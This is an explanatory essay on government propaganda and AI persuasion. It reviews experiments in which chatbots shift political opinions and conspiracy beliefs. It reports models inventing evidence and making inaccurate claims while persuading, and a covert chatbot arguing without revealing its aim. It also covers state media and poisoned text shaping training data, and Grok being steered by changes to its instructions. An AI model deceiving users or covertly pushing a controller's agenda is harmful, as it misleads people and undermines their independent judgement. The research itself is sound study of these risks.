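Some propaganda is so crude that it can hardly be meant to convince. Many viewers dislike and mock China's main television news programme, *Xinwen Lianbo*, which airs every evening at seven. The political scientist Haifeng Huang proposed in 2015 that such material signals a government's power, because only a powerful government could impose a tedious programme on the whole nation. In his account, people who see this power are less likely to challenge the government.

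Huang's first evidence came from Chinese college students. According to *Study*, a UC Merced news report on his work, the government's messages in political education courses generally didn't persuade students but did lead them to believe in its capacity for social control. Students who had absorbed more of this teaching were also less willing to dissent. However, Huang hadn't assigned students to receive more or less of it, so some other difference between them might have been responsible.

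Huang addressed this problem in an April 2016 experiment, reported in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018). He recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowdsourcing site and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read a gushing poem about President Xi Jinping's visit to state media, with a photograph of a slogan promising absolute loyalty. Another read a furious editorial against a property tycoon who had criticised the government. The third read a claim that 95% of overseas viewers had enjoyed the state's New Year television gala, and the fourth read no propaganda. All the participants then gave their opinions of the country and the government, and said how willing they would be to join a protest, which the questionnaire called a "collective walk", a well-understood code word.

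People who had read propaganda thought worse of the regime and were less willing to protest. Their attitudes were 0.19 points lower on an index with a range of five points, and their willingness to protest was 0.07 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The poem lowered attitudes the most, by 0.31 points, while the claim about the gala had no clear effect on attitudes, perhaps because its language was blander. Huang divided participants by education, political interest, national pride and belief in strong government, and no group became more favourable to the regime.

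The effects were small and were measured by survey answers, and the participants were mostly young and better educated than the general population. Some may have hidden their willingness to protest because the messages reminded them to be careful. But caution should also have made them praise the government, and they instead criticised it more. The results support the idea that propaganda can frighten people while making them like their rulers less. Huang warns that such compliance, which comes from fear or resignation, may not last if the regime's power falters.

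UC Merced describes other research in which rumours hostile to the Chinese government reduced people's trust in it, and official rebuttals typically restored little of that trust. People had learned to doubt official statements, even true ones, because the government had controlled information for years.

Propaganda may work less well in a crisis. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, note that extensive research has shown that propaganda builds support and deters protest in "normal" times, and they ask whether it still works during crises and changes of policy. There is good reason to doubt it, because a government that drops a policy after two years of explaining why it was essential has to persuade the same people that the change is wise.

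### What AI changes

Crude propaganda may make people dislike the regime, yet governments produce a lot of it. Huang suggests that they sometimes want the quick deterrent effect, and that officials used to old-fashioned methods find subtle propaganda harder to make. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, describe a shift towards films, music, video clips and games with an ideological message, but say that it remains unclear how widespread this softer material is and how well it works. Generative AI should make it much easier to produce. Officials who could once write only slogans can now ask for a pop song or a conversational answer to a common complaint, though people may not like the result.

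AI could also reduce the labour of censorship. Rulers have needed people to read what others write and decide what to remove, but a language model can do some of this work. In Guriev and Treisman's model, cheaper censorship would leave more money for living standards, so a ruler could silence more critics before the public noticed the cost.

Tailoring messages to each listener may matter more. German radio broadcast the same antisemitic programmes everywhere, including in towns where people were repelled by them. An AI system could avoid much of that backlash by talking about order to one person and jobs to another. Auditors would probably also catch fewer false claims, because they would have no common text to check. In the worked example, this would lower *d*, perhaps so far that the audit no longer constrained the ministry.

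Unlike a broadcast, a chatbot can reply to someone who says that her payment was late. It could apologise, explain the delay and tell her that such delays are unusual. Experiments have begun to measure how much such conversations change people's minds. These replies might help a ministry with a poor record, though they would also help one with a good record that people had misunderstood.

None of this makes a distrusted source credible. In the worked example, acceptances were limited to 60 because citizens knew the ministry's motives and allowed for them, and better writers would not have raised that limit. AI could get around this if people didn't know whose interests an answer served. Someone who has had years of reliable help from an assistant with recipes and tax forms may trust it far more than she trusts the ministry, so a government that secretly influenced the assistant would benefit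 from trust it had not earned. If the influence became public, the assistant might lose that trust quickly, just as citizens stop believing a statistics office that they think the ministry overrules too often.

People's attention is also limited. Producing a thousand times as many articles doesn't give anyone more hours to read them, and the students in Beijing ignored news that was a few clicks away. But people bring their own questions to an assistant, so whoever shapes its answers has less need to attract an audience. Low demand for censored news would help them too, since a person who doesn't suspect that something is missing has no reason to ask about it.

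AI that works quietly is also poorly suited to showing strength. *Xinwen Lianbo* intimidates people partly because everyone knows that everyone else has to put up with it. A gentle, personal answer on a phone shows nobody how powerful the government is. A ruler who wanted to intimidate people with AI would have to make the control obvious, for example by having every assistant recite the same praise, and would then probably suffer the loss in public opinion that Huang measured.

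People's own experience is still the strongest limit on how far rulers can win acceptance by controlling information, because messages can't make up for money missing from a bank account. But it limits a ruler only when enough people share it. Everyone notices when prices double. If an automated benefit system wrongly refuses 2% of claims, those claimants know something went wrong in their own case, but the other 98% have been paid on time and have good reason to believe a report that the system works.

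## How far can AI change minds in experiments?

To measure how much a conversation with an AI changes people's views, researchers usually use a method like the one Hewitt and colleagues used for DeliberationBench. They ask people before and after the conversation how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, and compare their answers with those of a control group that hears no argument for the statement. They assign people to the groups at random, so any difference that emerges between the groups is probably due to the argument.

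Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the group that hears the argument finishes at 61 while the control group finishes at 51. The effect is 10 points rather than 11, because the control group moved by one point without hearing the argument. The same average effect can come from very different individual results. The argument may have moved everyone by 10 points, or it may have moved one person in five by 50 points and the rest not at all.

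### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments of this kind with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 positions on political issues from housing to national security. On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by about nine points.

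In a British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations persuaded people more than written messages did. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 3.6 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in their American experiments. But a difference of three or four points is easy to miss in a small study, so the British result seems the better guide.

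Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in pre-training computation increased the effect by about 1.6 points. Post-training could make a bigger difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were probably the same size, but the newer one moved opinion by 3.5 points more. OpenAI's methods are not public, so outsiders can't tell which change was responsible.

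The researchers also tried training models directly for persuasion. They used tens of thousands of earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, openly available model, from about six points to about nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The method added much less to models that companies had already trained heavily. A firm with a leading model and secret training methods may therefore have an advantage, but not a monopoly, because a model that runs on a laptop can achieve most of the same persuasive effect.

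Giving the models information about participants, such as their age, party and reasons for their view, added only about 0.4 points. Personalisation therefore seems less important than the history of German radio might suggest. But even a chatbot without a profile responds to what the person has just typed, so the experiments show only what a profile adds to a conversation that is already fairly personal.

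The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. The most effective, to present facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on campaigning did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out personal experiences. Across the instructions, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

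### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to present facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instruction moved opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims made with that combination were inaccurate.

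The false claims don't seem to be why people changed their minds. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes uses up the good ones and moves on to doubtful ones. If so, a government with a strong case could drop the false claims and still be almost as persuasive, while one with a weak case would soon run short of good facts.

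In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The American shift was nearly four points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes of conversation, according to *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025). That is less than half the average effect in the British experiments, perhaps because Americans had firmer opinions of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris than most people have of a housing policy.

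The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a warning does not prevent all persuasion. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) are troubled that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when explicitly told to be truthful. A model may simply have learned more sound arguments for one side than for the other.

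### Debaters, canvassers and a speed limit

These effects would matter less if a good human campaigner could match them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all, that set AI against people with some skill or training in persuasion. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues. In the three experiments on political opinions, the AI moved people by about 13 points, and every group of humans did worse:

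| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
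| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace and length. Without those limits, it produced 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. With them, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and participants said they learned less from it and found its arguments weaker.

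This is good evidence that the AI won by writing more, but it is less clear that the number of claims explains the result. According to the paper's figures, the debaters made only about five claims per conversation even after coaching. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and still only tied with them. The debaters may have chosen better arguments, or each extra claim may have less effect than the one before.

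Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. A pound is not much, but giving money away is better evidence of persuasion than moving a slider.

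### Does the truth have an advantage?

Most of these experiments concerned policies on which reasonable people disagree, so they provide little evidence on whether it is easier to persuade people of something true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 3,996 Americans in four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the studies, the researchers allowed it to invent evidence. They used no control group, because earlier studies with the same method had found essentially no change in belief among people who talked about something else.

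In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against them. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The standard version had similar effects in both directions, and it complied 97% of the time when asked to promote a conspiracy theory. Accurate arguments produced large changes of mind more often. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

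Costello and colleagues' participants didn't know what the researchers had told the AI to argue, and on average their beliefs moved in whichever direction it argued. The citizens in the example of the lenient test, by contrast, allowed for the ministries' motives.

People also trusted AI more afterwards. In the first study, trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among those the AI had misled and by 0.37 among the others. The gap is small, and in the second study it could have been due to chance. One sentence about the combined results gives the larger rise as the other group's, which conflicts with the separate results and may be a mistake. Participants also rated the misleading AI as more informative and less adversarial, probably partly because it agreed with something they already half suspected.

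The false beliefs were easy to correct. The researchers told the misled participants that the AI might have lied to them, then had a second AI rebut the false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, which left it 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. One participant in the second study was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

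But the correction came immediately, from an AI that had the whole transcript. A ministry's critics would usually respond later, without knowing what each citizen's assistant had said.

### Requiring accuracy

In the third study, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when arguing for conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, but stayed at about 11 when arguing against them. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued the opposite as it set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it was still less persuasive than before. The researchers had registered the designs of the other studies in advance but not this one, though the difference was large.

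The instruction didn't remove the effect, though only 6% of the claims for the conspiracy theories were now clearly false. The model could still pick out suggestive facts and omit the context that gave them an innocent explanation. Misleading people with true statements, as the tax office did in its leaflet, is called paltering. A rule that every claim must be accurate would therefore weaken a misleading campaign without stopping it.

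The fourth study compared four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed to convince. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions. Claude made false claims about half as often as Gemini and Grok but was at least as persuasive, which fits the earlier finding that lies add little persuasive power.

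Participants in this study also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would share a post supporting a theory fell by 24 percentage points when the AI argued against the theory, but rose by at most nine points when the AI argued for it, a rise that could have been due to chance. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe. A campaign that changed private opinions might therefore take longer to affect public argument, where it could influence others.

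### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a larger decline in a follow-up survey from September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on political issues. Among the people who answered it, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI were no longer clearly more generous after about four and a half months.

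An effect that fades within months could still decide a referendum held next week, but it would not by itself keep a public content with an automated benefit office for years. However, people may talk to an assistant every day, and these experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would maintain or strengthen the effect. They also don't show how long belief in a false conspiracy theory would last uncorrected, because the researchers corrected it straight away, for good ethical reasons.

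### From opinions to obedience

Persuaders have unusually good conditions in laboratory experiments. Participants have set aside time for a paid survey, and they hear one argument with no opponent to answer it. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their basic fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations seem to have held their interest. But someone who wants help with a recipe may not spend a quarter of an hour on a disputed policy. Researchers have also tested persuasion in more ordinary conditions, in an eight-week field experiment.

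The researchers also chose people and issues for which opinions had room to change. Costello and colleagues accepted only participants who rated their theory between 25 and 75 out of 100. For their first set of issues, Hackenburg and colleagues picked policies with moderate public support. Opinions about who has the right to rule might be harder to change, since people may have held them since childhood. But few people have thought much about whether a computer should assess their taxes, and such barely formed views may be easy to change.

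None of these experiments measured whether people became more willing to submit to an authority. The closest measure is Costello and colleagues' question about whether people generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT.

Trust might still matter indirectly. Across the four studies, people who already trusted AI shifted their views further in whichever direction it argued, and in the first study the conversations raised trust. Each conversation could therefore make the next one more persuasive. But frequent users of AI shifted less than other people, so experience with these systems may make people harder to persuade.

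## Does AI persuasion work in ordinary life?

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes may give it few chances to argue about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) measured how much a chatbot could persuade people during such use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

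Over eight weeks, the covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 typically lie about 25 points from the average (one standard deviation), the open conversation moved them by nine points and the covert chatbot by less than one. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the open conversation produced a shift of 21 percentage points and the covert chatbot a shift of 1.

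An effect as small as 0.034 is hard to measure. If the three groups were of equal size, each had about 1,050 people, and two random groups of that size would typically differ by about 0.04 standard deviations by chance alone. Adjusting for people's earlier answers reduces this noise, but the true effect could still be zero or twice the estimate. Even at twice the estimate, it would be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

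### Why the covert chatbot did so little

The covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when the policy came up in conversation. Even when people talk to an AI about politics, they seldom want a debate. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that looking for information, writing and working on documents made up 89.5% of users' requests in political conversations. If someone talks to a chatbot five times a day and one conversation in 100 touches on the policy, it will come up about three times in eight weeks.

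Users can also leave before the AI has much chance to persuade them. Someone who wants help shortening an email about the minimum wage will probably take the shorter email and go. In an open conversation, the AI can spend several minutes presenting facts, the most effective approach in Hackenburg's British experiments. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade.

Secrecy probably explains less of the gap. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The chatbot told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI, and it was equally persuasive in both cases. Hiding a motive is different from hiding an identity, but voters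 in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments knew the AI's motive and were still persuaded.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for a policy that people rarely discuss. But he tested one economic policy, and people may hold firmer views on economic policy than on whether a computer should decide benefit claims. His chatbot also argued against each person's own view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. A ministry would push everyone the same way, and people might then repeat the message to each other. A chatbot could also raise the subject itself instead of waiting for users to do so, at the risk of annoying them or being detected. Kalla's participants could still read newspapers and talk to friends, so the experiment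 does not show what would happen if most of their sources leaned the same way.

Experiments like this are rare, partly because it is hard to persuade people covertly while treating them ethically. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines a discontinued experiment in which University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments in an online debating forum without authorisation.

### The 2026 midterms

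Campaigns in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 used AI to try to influence voters outside an experimental setting. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Sponsors spent over $187 million promoting them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

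AI-generated advertisements still made up less than 2% of the $10.8 billion in political advertising that Campaigns & Elections' *Political Ad Spending Expected to Hit Nearly $11 Billion in 2026* projects for the election cycle. Many of them were also crude. One showed a Democratic candidate for the Senate and his allies plotting inside a Trojan horse. A voter in Texas told NHPR that he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake", but couldn't remember any details. An advertisement with an AI-generated picture can't answer a viewer's objection as a chatbot can, so these failures are weak evidence about chatbots.

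Some campaigns did use chatbots to canvass voters by text message, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. A campaign gives a vendor its speeches, press releases and website, and an AI agent texts voters and answers their questions from this material. One vendor's system then scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). The campaign can read the conversations.

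Most people ignored the texts. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations. A partner at Vector said 10% to 20% of the people who reply keep texting for at least an hour.

In Chen and Kalla's tuition experiment, the conversations raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points. If Vector's conversations had worked equally well, 3 million texts would have changed roughly 4,500 people's minds. The real number is probably lower, because people who answer a campaign's texts may already support it.

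Foreign campaigns also had trouble finding an audience. CNA, citing the network analysis firm Graphika, reports that three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger aimed more than 150,000 posts at elections in three countries and used over 1,000 automated accounts to boost them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that some earlier operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But researchers can count only the operations they find, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to detect.

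### Would a successful campaign have shown up in the results?

Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, since they bought most of the AI advertisements. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one.

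If a candidate would have lost by nine points without AI advertisements and lost by eight with them, the advertisements worked, but the only visible result is a defeat. Polls can't easily isolate the effect either, because a poll taken after the advertisements have run already includes some of it, and polls can be wrong by several points for unrelated reasons. At $100 for each persuaded voter, Chen and colleagues' estimate for ordinary campaigning, $187 million would have persuaded about 1.9 million people. Even that effect, spread over contests across the country, could be hard to detect when polls are off by four points.

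Vector Political and Parsi used AI to help Democrats, who won in a landslide, but that victory doesn't show that the text messages worked either. To isolate the messages' effect, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters received them.

Election results also can't show whether slower changes are happening. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a gradual loss of trust in institutions, partly because the existence of fakes lets people dismiss real evidence.

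### What voters learn when they ask

Voters also go to chatbots themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed a representative sample of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used chatbots to look for information directly relevant to their vote.

AISI then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated how much they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They researched two of these subjects, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with both tools. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

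This is reassuring about misinformation, at least for short sessions with the few models tested, but less so about persuasion. True facts chosen to support one side, like those in the tax office's leaflet, would also improve people's answers.

### Attention and its price

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuasiveness is the "easy" part. He thinks it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. Tadepalli similarly argues that people who volunteer for an experiment have already agreed to listen and probably don't hold their views very strongly, while a canvasser first has to get people to listen.

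Chen and colleagues distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that most research on AI persuasion covers only acceptance. In their experiments, with 10,417 people in all, chatbots were about as persuasive as a three-minute video or real campaign advertisements once people were paying attention. After simulating the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. They still judged that traditional campaigning was much easier to expand.

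AI persuasion can be cheap per person and still change few minds. The cost of persuading one person is the cost of starting a conversation divided by the share of conversations that succeed. If a text cost five cents, Vector's 86 texts per conversation would cost $4.30. If 13% of conversations succeeded, each changed mind would cost about $33, before the vendor's fees. That would be a low price, but the firm would still have changed only 4,500 minds. To change ten times as many, it would need 30 million texts, and voters would probably answer a smaller share of them as the number grew.

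*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven newer models, tested on 19,145 people, outperformed standard campaign advertisements. The earlier cost estimate may therefore be too high for today's chatbots. But even a more persuasive model cannot persuade the 85 people who never open the conversation.

### Assistants people already use

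A company whose assistant millions of people use every day can reach them without sending texts. Reaching one more user costs it almost nothing, so even a method that persuaded one user in 1,000 could be worthwhile. Politics also comes up in many users' conversations. Researchers at Princeton had people in five states with close Senate races put election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that, according to ChatGPT, 41% of participants before the election and 50% after it had past conversations that included politics, elections or government. These figures may be too high, since the participants had just asked a series of election questions.

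ChatGPT, the best-known assistant, seems to have made little use of this position so far. Before the election, it explicitly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A week after the election, it named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616. The lack of visible AI persuasion in 2026 may therefore partly reflect restraint by AI companies, and a company could abandon that restraint.

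But Kalla's participants also had a chatbot available for eight weeks, and it tried to persuade them. Paying attention to the chatbot did not mean they paid attention to the policy. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the reply, that daily access to people is enough to change their politics within a few months.

Small shifts might still add up over years. Whether they do depends mostly on how much of each shift lasts. Suppose an assistant adds 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks and some fixed share of the accumulated shift survives the next eight weeks. The total approaches 0.034 divided by the share that fades:

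| Share that survives eight weeks | Largest total shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 16% | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.34 |
| 100% | No limit; 1.1 after five years |

The first row roughly matches the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, if the effect keeps fading at the rate they measured over the first month. The second matches the slower fading in Chen and Kalla's tuition experiment, where 57% of the effect remained after five weeks. In both cases, the assistant would have to keep arguing for years to maintain a shift hardly larger than that of the first eight weeks. Years of covert persuasion would match the effect of one open conversation only if about 90% of each shift survived.

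These rates come from single conversations, and people may remember a message better if they hear it repeatedly. Shifts in opinion probably fade partly because people hear other views afterwards. If their other sources agreed with the assistant, more of each shift might last, and the table shows that the total shift rises steeply when nearly all of each one lasts. Nobody has run an experiment long enough to test this.

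The attention argument is also weaker for automated authority than for election campaigns, because automated decisions give people a reason to ask AI about them. A claimant whose benefit has just fallen may show the letter to an AI assistant the same day and read the reply carefully. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found that people already turn to AI about state services, taxation and courts, and that much of this use involves the documents that public programmes require. The assistant wouldn't have to steer the claimant towards the subject before telling her that the decision was fair, or that she has a month to appeal.

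## Who can shape what AI systems tell people?

An AI assistant might tell the claimant that the decision was fair, or that she has a month to appeal. Its answer depends on the text the model learned from, how its developer trained and instructed it afterwards, and which pages it finds when it searches the web. Different people control each of these. A government that wanted a favourable answer could order the developer to provide one, or fill the web with favourable text and wait for the model to learn from it.

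### State media in the training text

The second method already works to some extent, although probably nobody planned it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied articles that the Chinese government had written or selected for publication: 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models.

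About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the collection and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who removed those sites would miss most of the material.

AI companies rarely reveal what data their models were trained on, so the researchers gave commercial GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state material. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web, so their training data probably included the state material.

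Waight and colleagues tested what such text does to a model by continuing the pre-training of Llama 2, an openly available model, on different sets of Chinese documents. When asked about China's government in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. The original model described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it described China as a democracy. Other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, so the events covered don't seem to explain the whole effect of the scripts.

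Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but saw no difference on questions unrelated to China. The researchers also tested models' answers about 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, the answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

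People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, which would produce some of this gap without any state control. The Llama experiment makes that explanation less convincing, but Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles probably changed it more than they would change a large commercial model. Together, the studies are fairly strong evidence that state media affects what chatbots say, but they don't show how large the effect is.

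Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases and uses a language that few people outside its country write. A ministry in a small country might therefore have more influence over answers in its own language than a much richer American agency has over answers in English. State-owned outlets also have an advantage because their articles are often free to read, while many newspapers charge. The benefit ministry could shape an assistant's answers by publishing the same defence of its system every week, even if it never thought about AI.

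Someone might be able to corrupt a model by changing very little of its training text. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a model's medical training text with misinformation. The model gave measurably more harmful answers, and standard tests didn't detect the problem. The researchers controlled the training text, though, while an outsider would have to get false pages past a company's filters.

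### What the developer adds

Developers have more direct control. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) reports that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square and Taiwanese independence. It traces these refusals to a document from a Chinese standards committee, which bars generative AI from producing content that violates the country's "core socialist values". In this case the state decides part of what the company must train its model to do.

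Refusing to answer is a clumsy way to win acceptance, because it shows users that the company won't discuss something. A claimant would probably look elsewhere if an assistant refused to talk about benefit appeals, but she would have no reason to if it gave her a reassuring answer that omitted the fourteen-month wait.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, promoted conspiracy theories about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Mitra and colleagues write that Musk had helped to popularise these theories. xAI acknowledged that a change to the chatbot's response software had steered it towards a political topic. Two months later, Grok posted racist and antisemitic material after a change in its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims.

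People noticed both incidents because the replies were so strange. An instruction to describe automated decisions as "efficient and fair" would attract much less attention. Known cases of tampering are therefore likely to be the crude ones, and they provide little evidence of how common subtle tampering is.

Even a rule that looks harmless can slant an AI system's answers. The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", which uses Grok to add context to posts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested it on posts about abortion. Grok's context agreed more often with posts that opposed abortion than with posts that supported abortion rights. The researchers were able to trace the difference to one guideline in Grok's instructions because X had published how the feature works.

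Governments can also influence developers through what they buy. In July 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Mitra and colleagues, it prohibits federal agencies from buying models that incorporate concepts such as critical race theory and systemic racism. The order describes this as protection against ideological bias, while Mitra and colleagues call it an attempt to force the government's ideology on AI companies.

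An American company can refuse these terms if it is willing to lose its federal customers, whereas the Chinese requirement applies to all generative AI in China. But if keeping a separate version for the government is expensive, a company might give everyone the version that satisfies the order. The order would then affect what a claimant reads at home, even though it only restricts what officials may buy.

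### Writing for the chatbot

An assistant that searches the web depends on whoever wrote the pages it finds, and political campaigns have started to take advantage of this. According to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention*, a candidate for the regional transit district's board in the Denver area found that chatbots didn't recognise the election he was running in. He arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that the site would list the contest. Jordan Haines, whose organisation advised him, says candidates have "more control than they realize" over what chatbots say about them.

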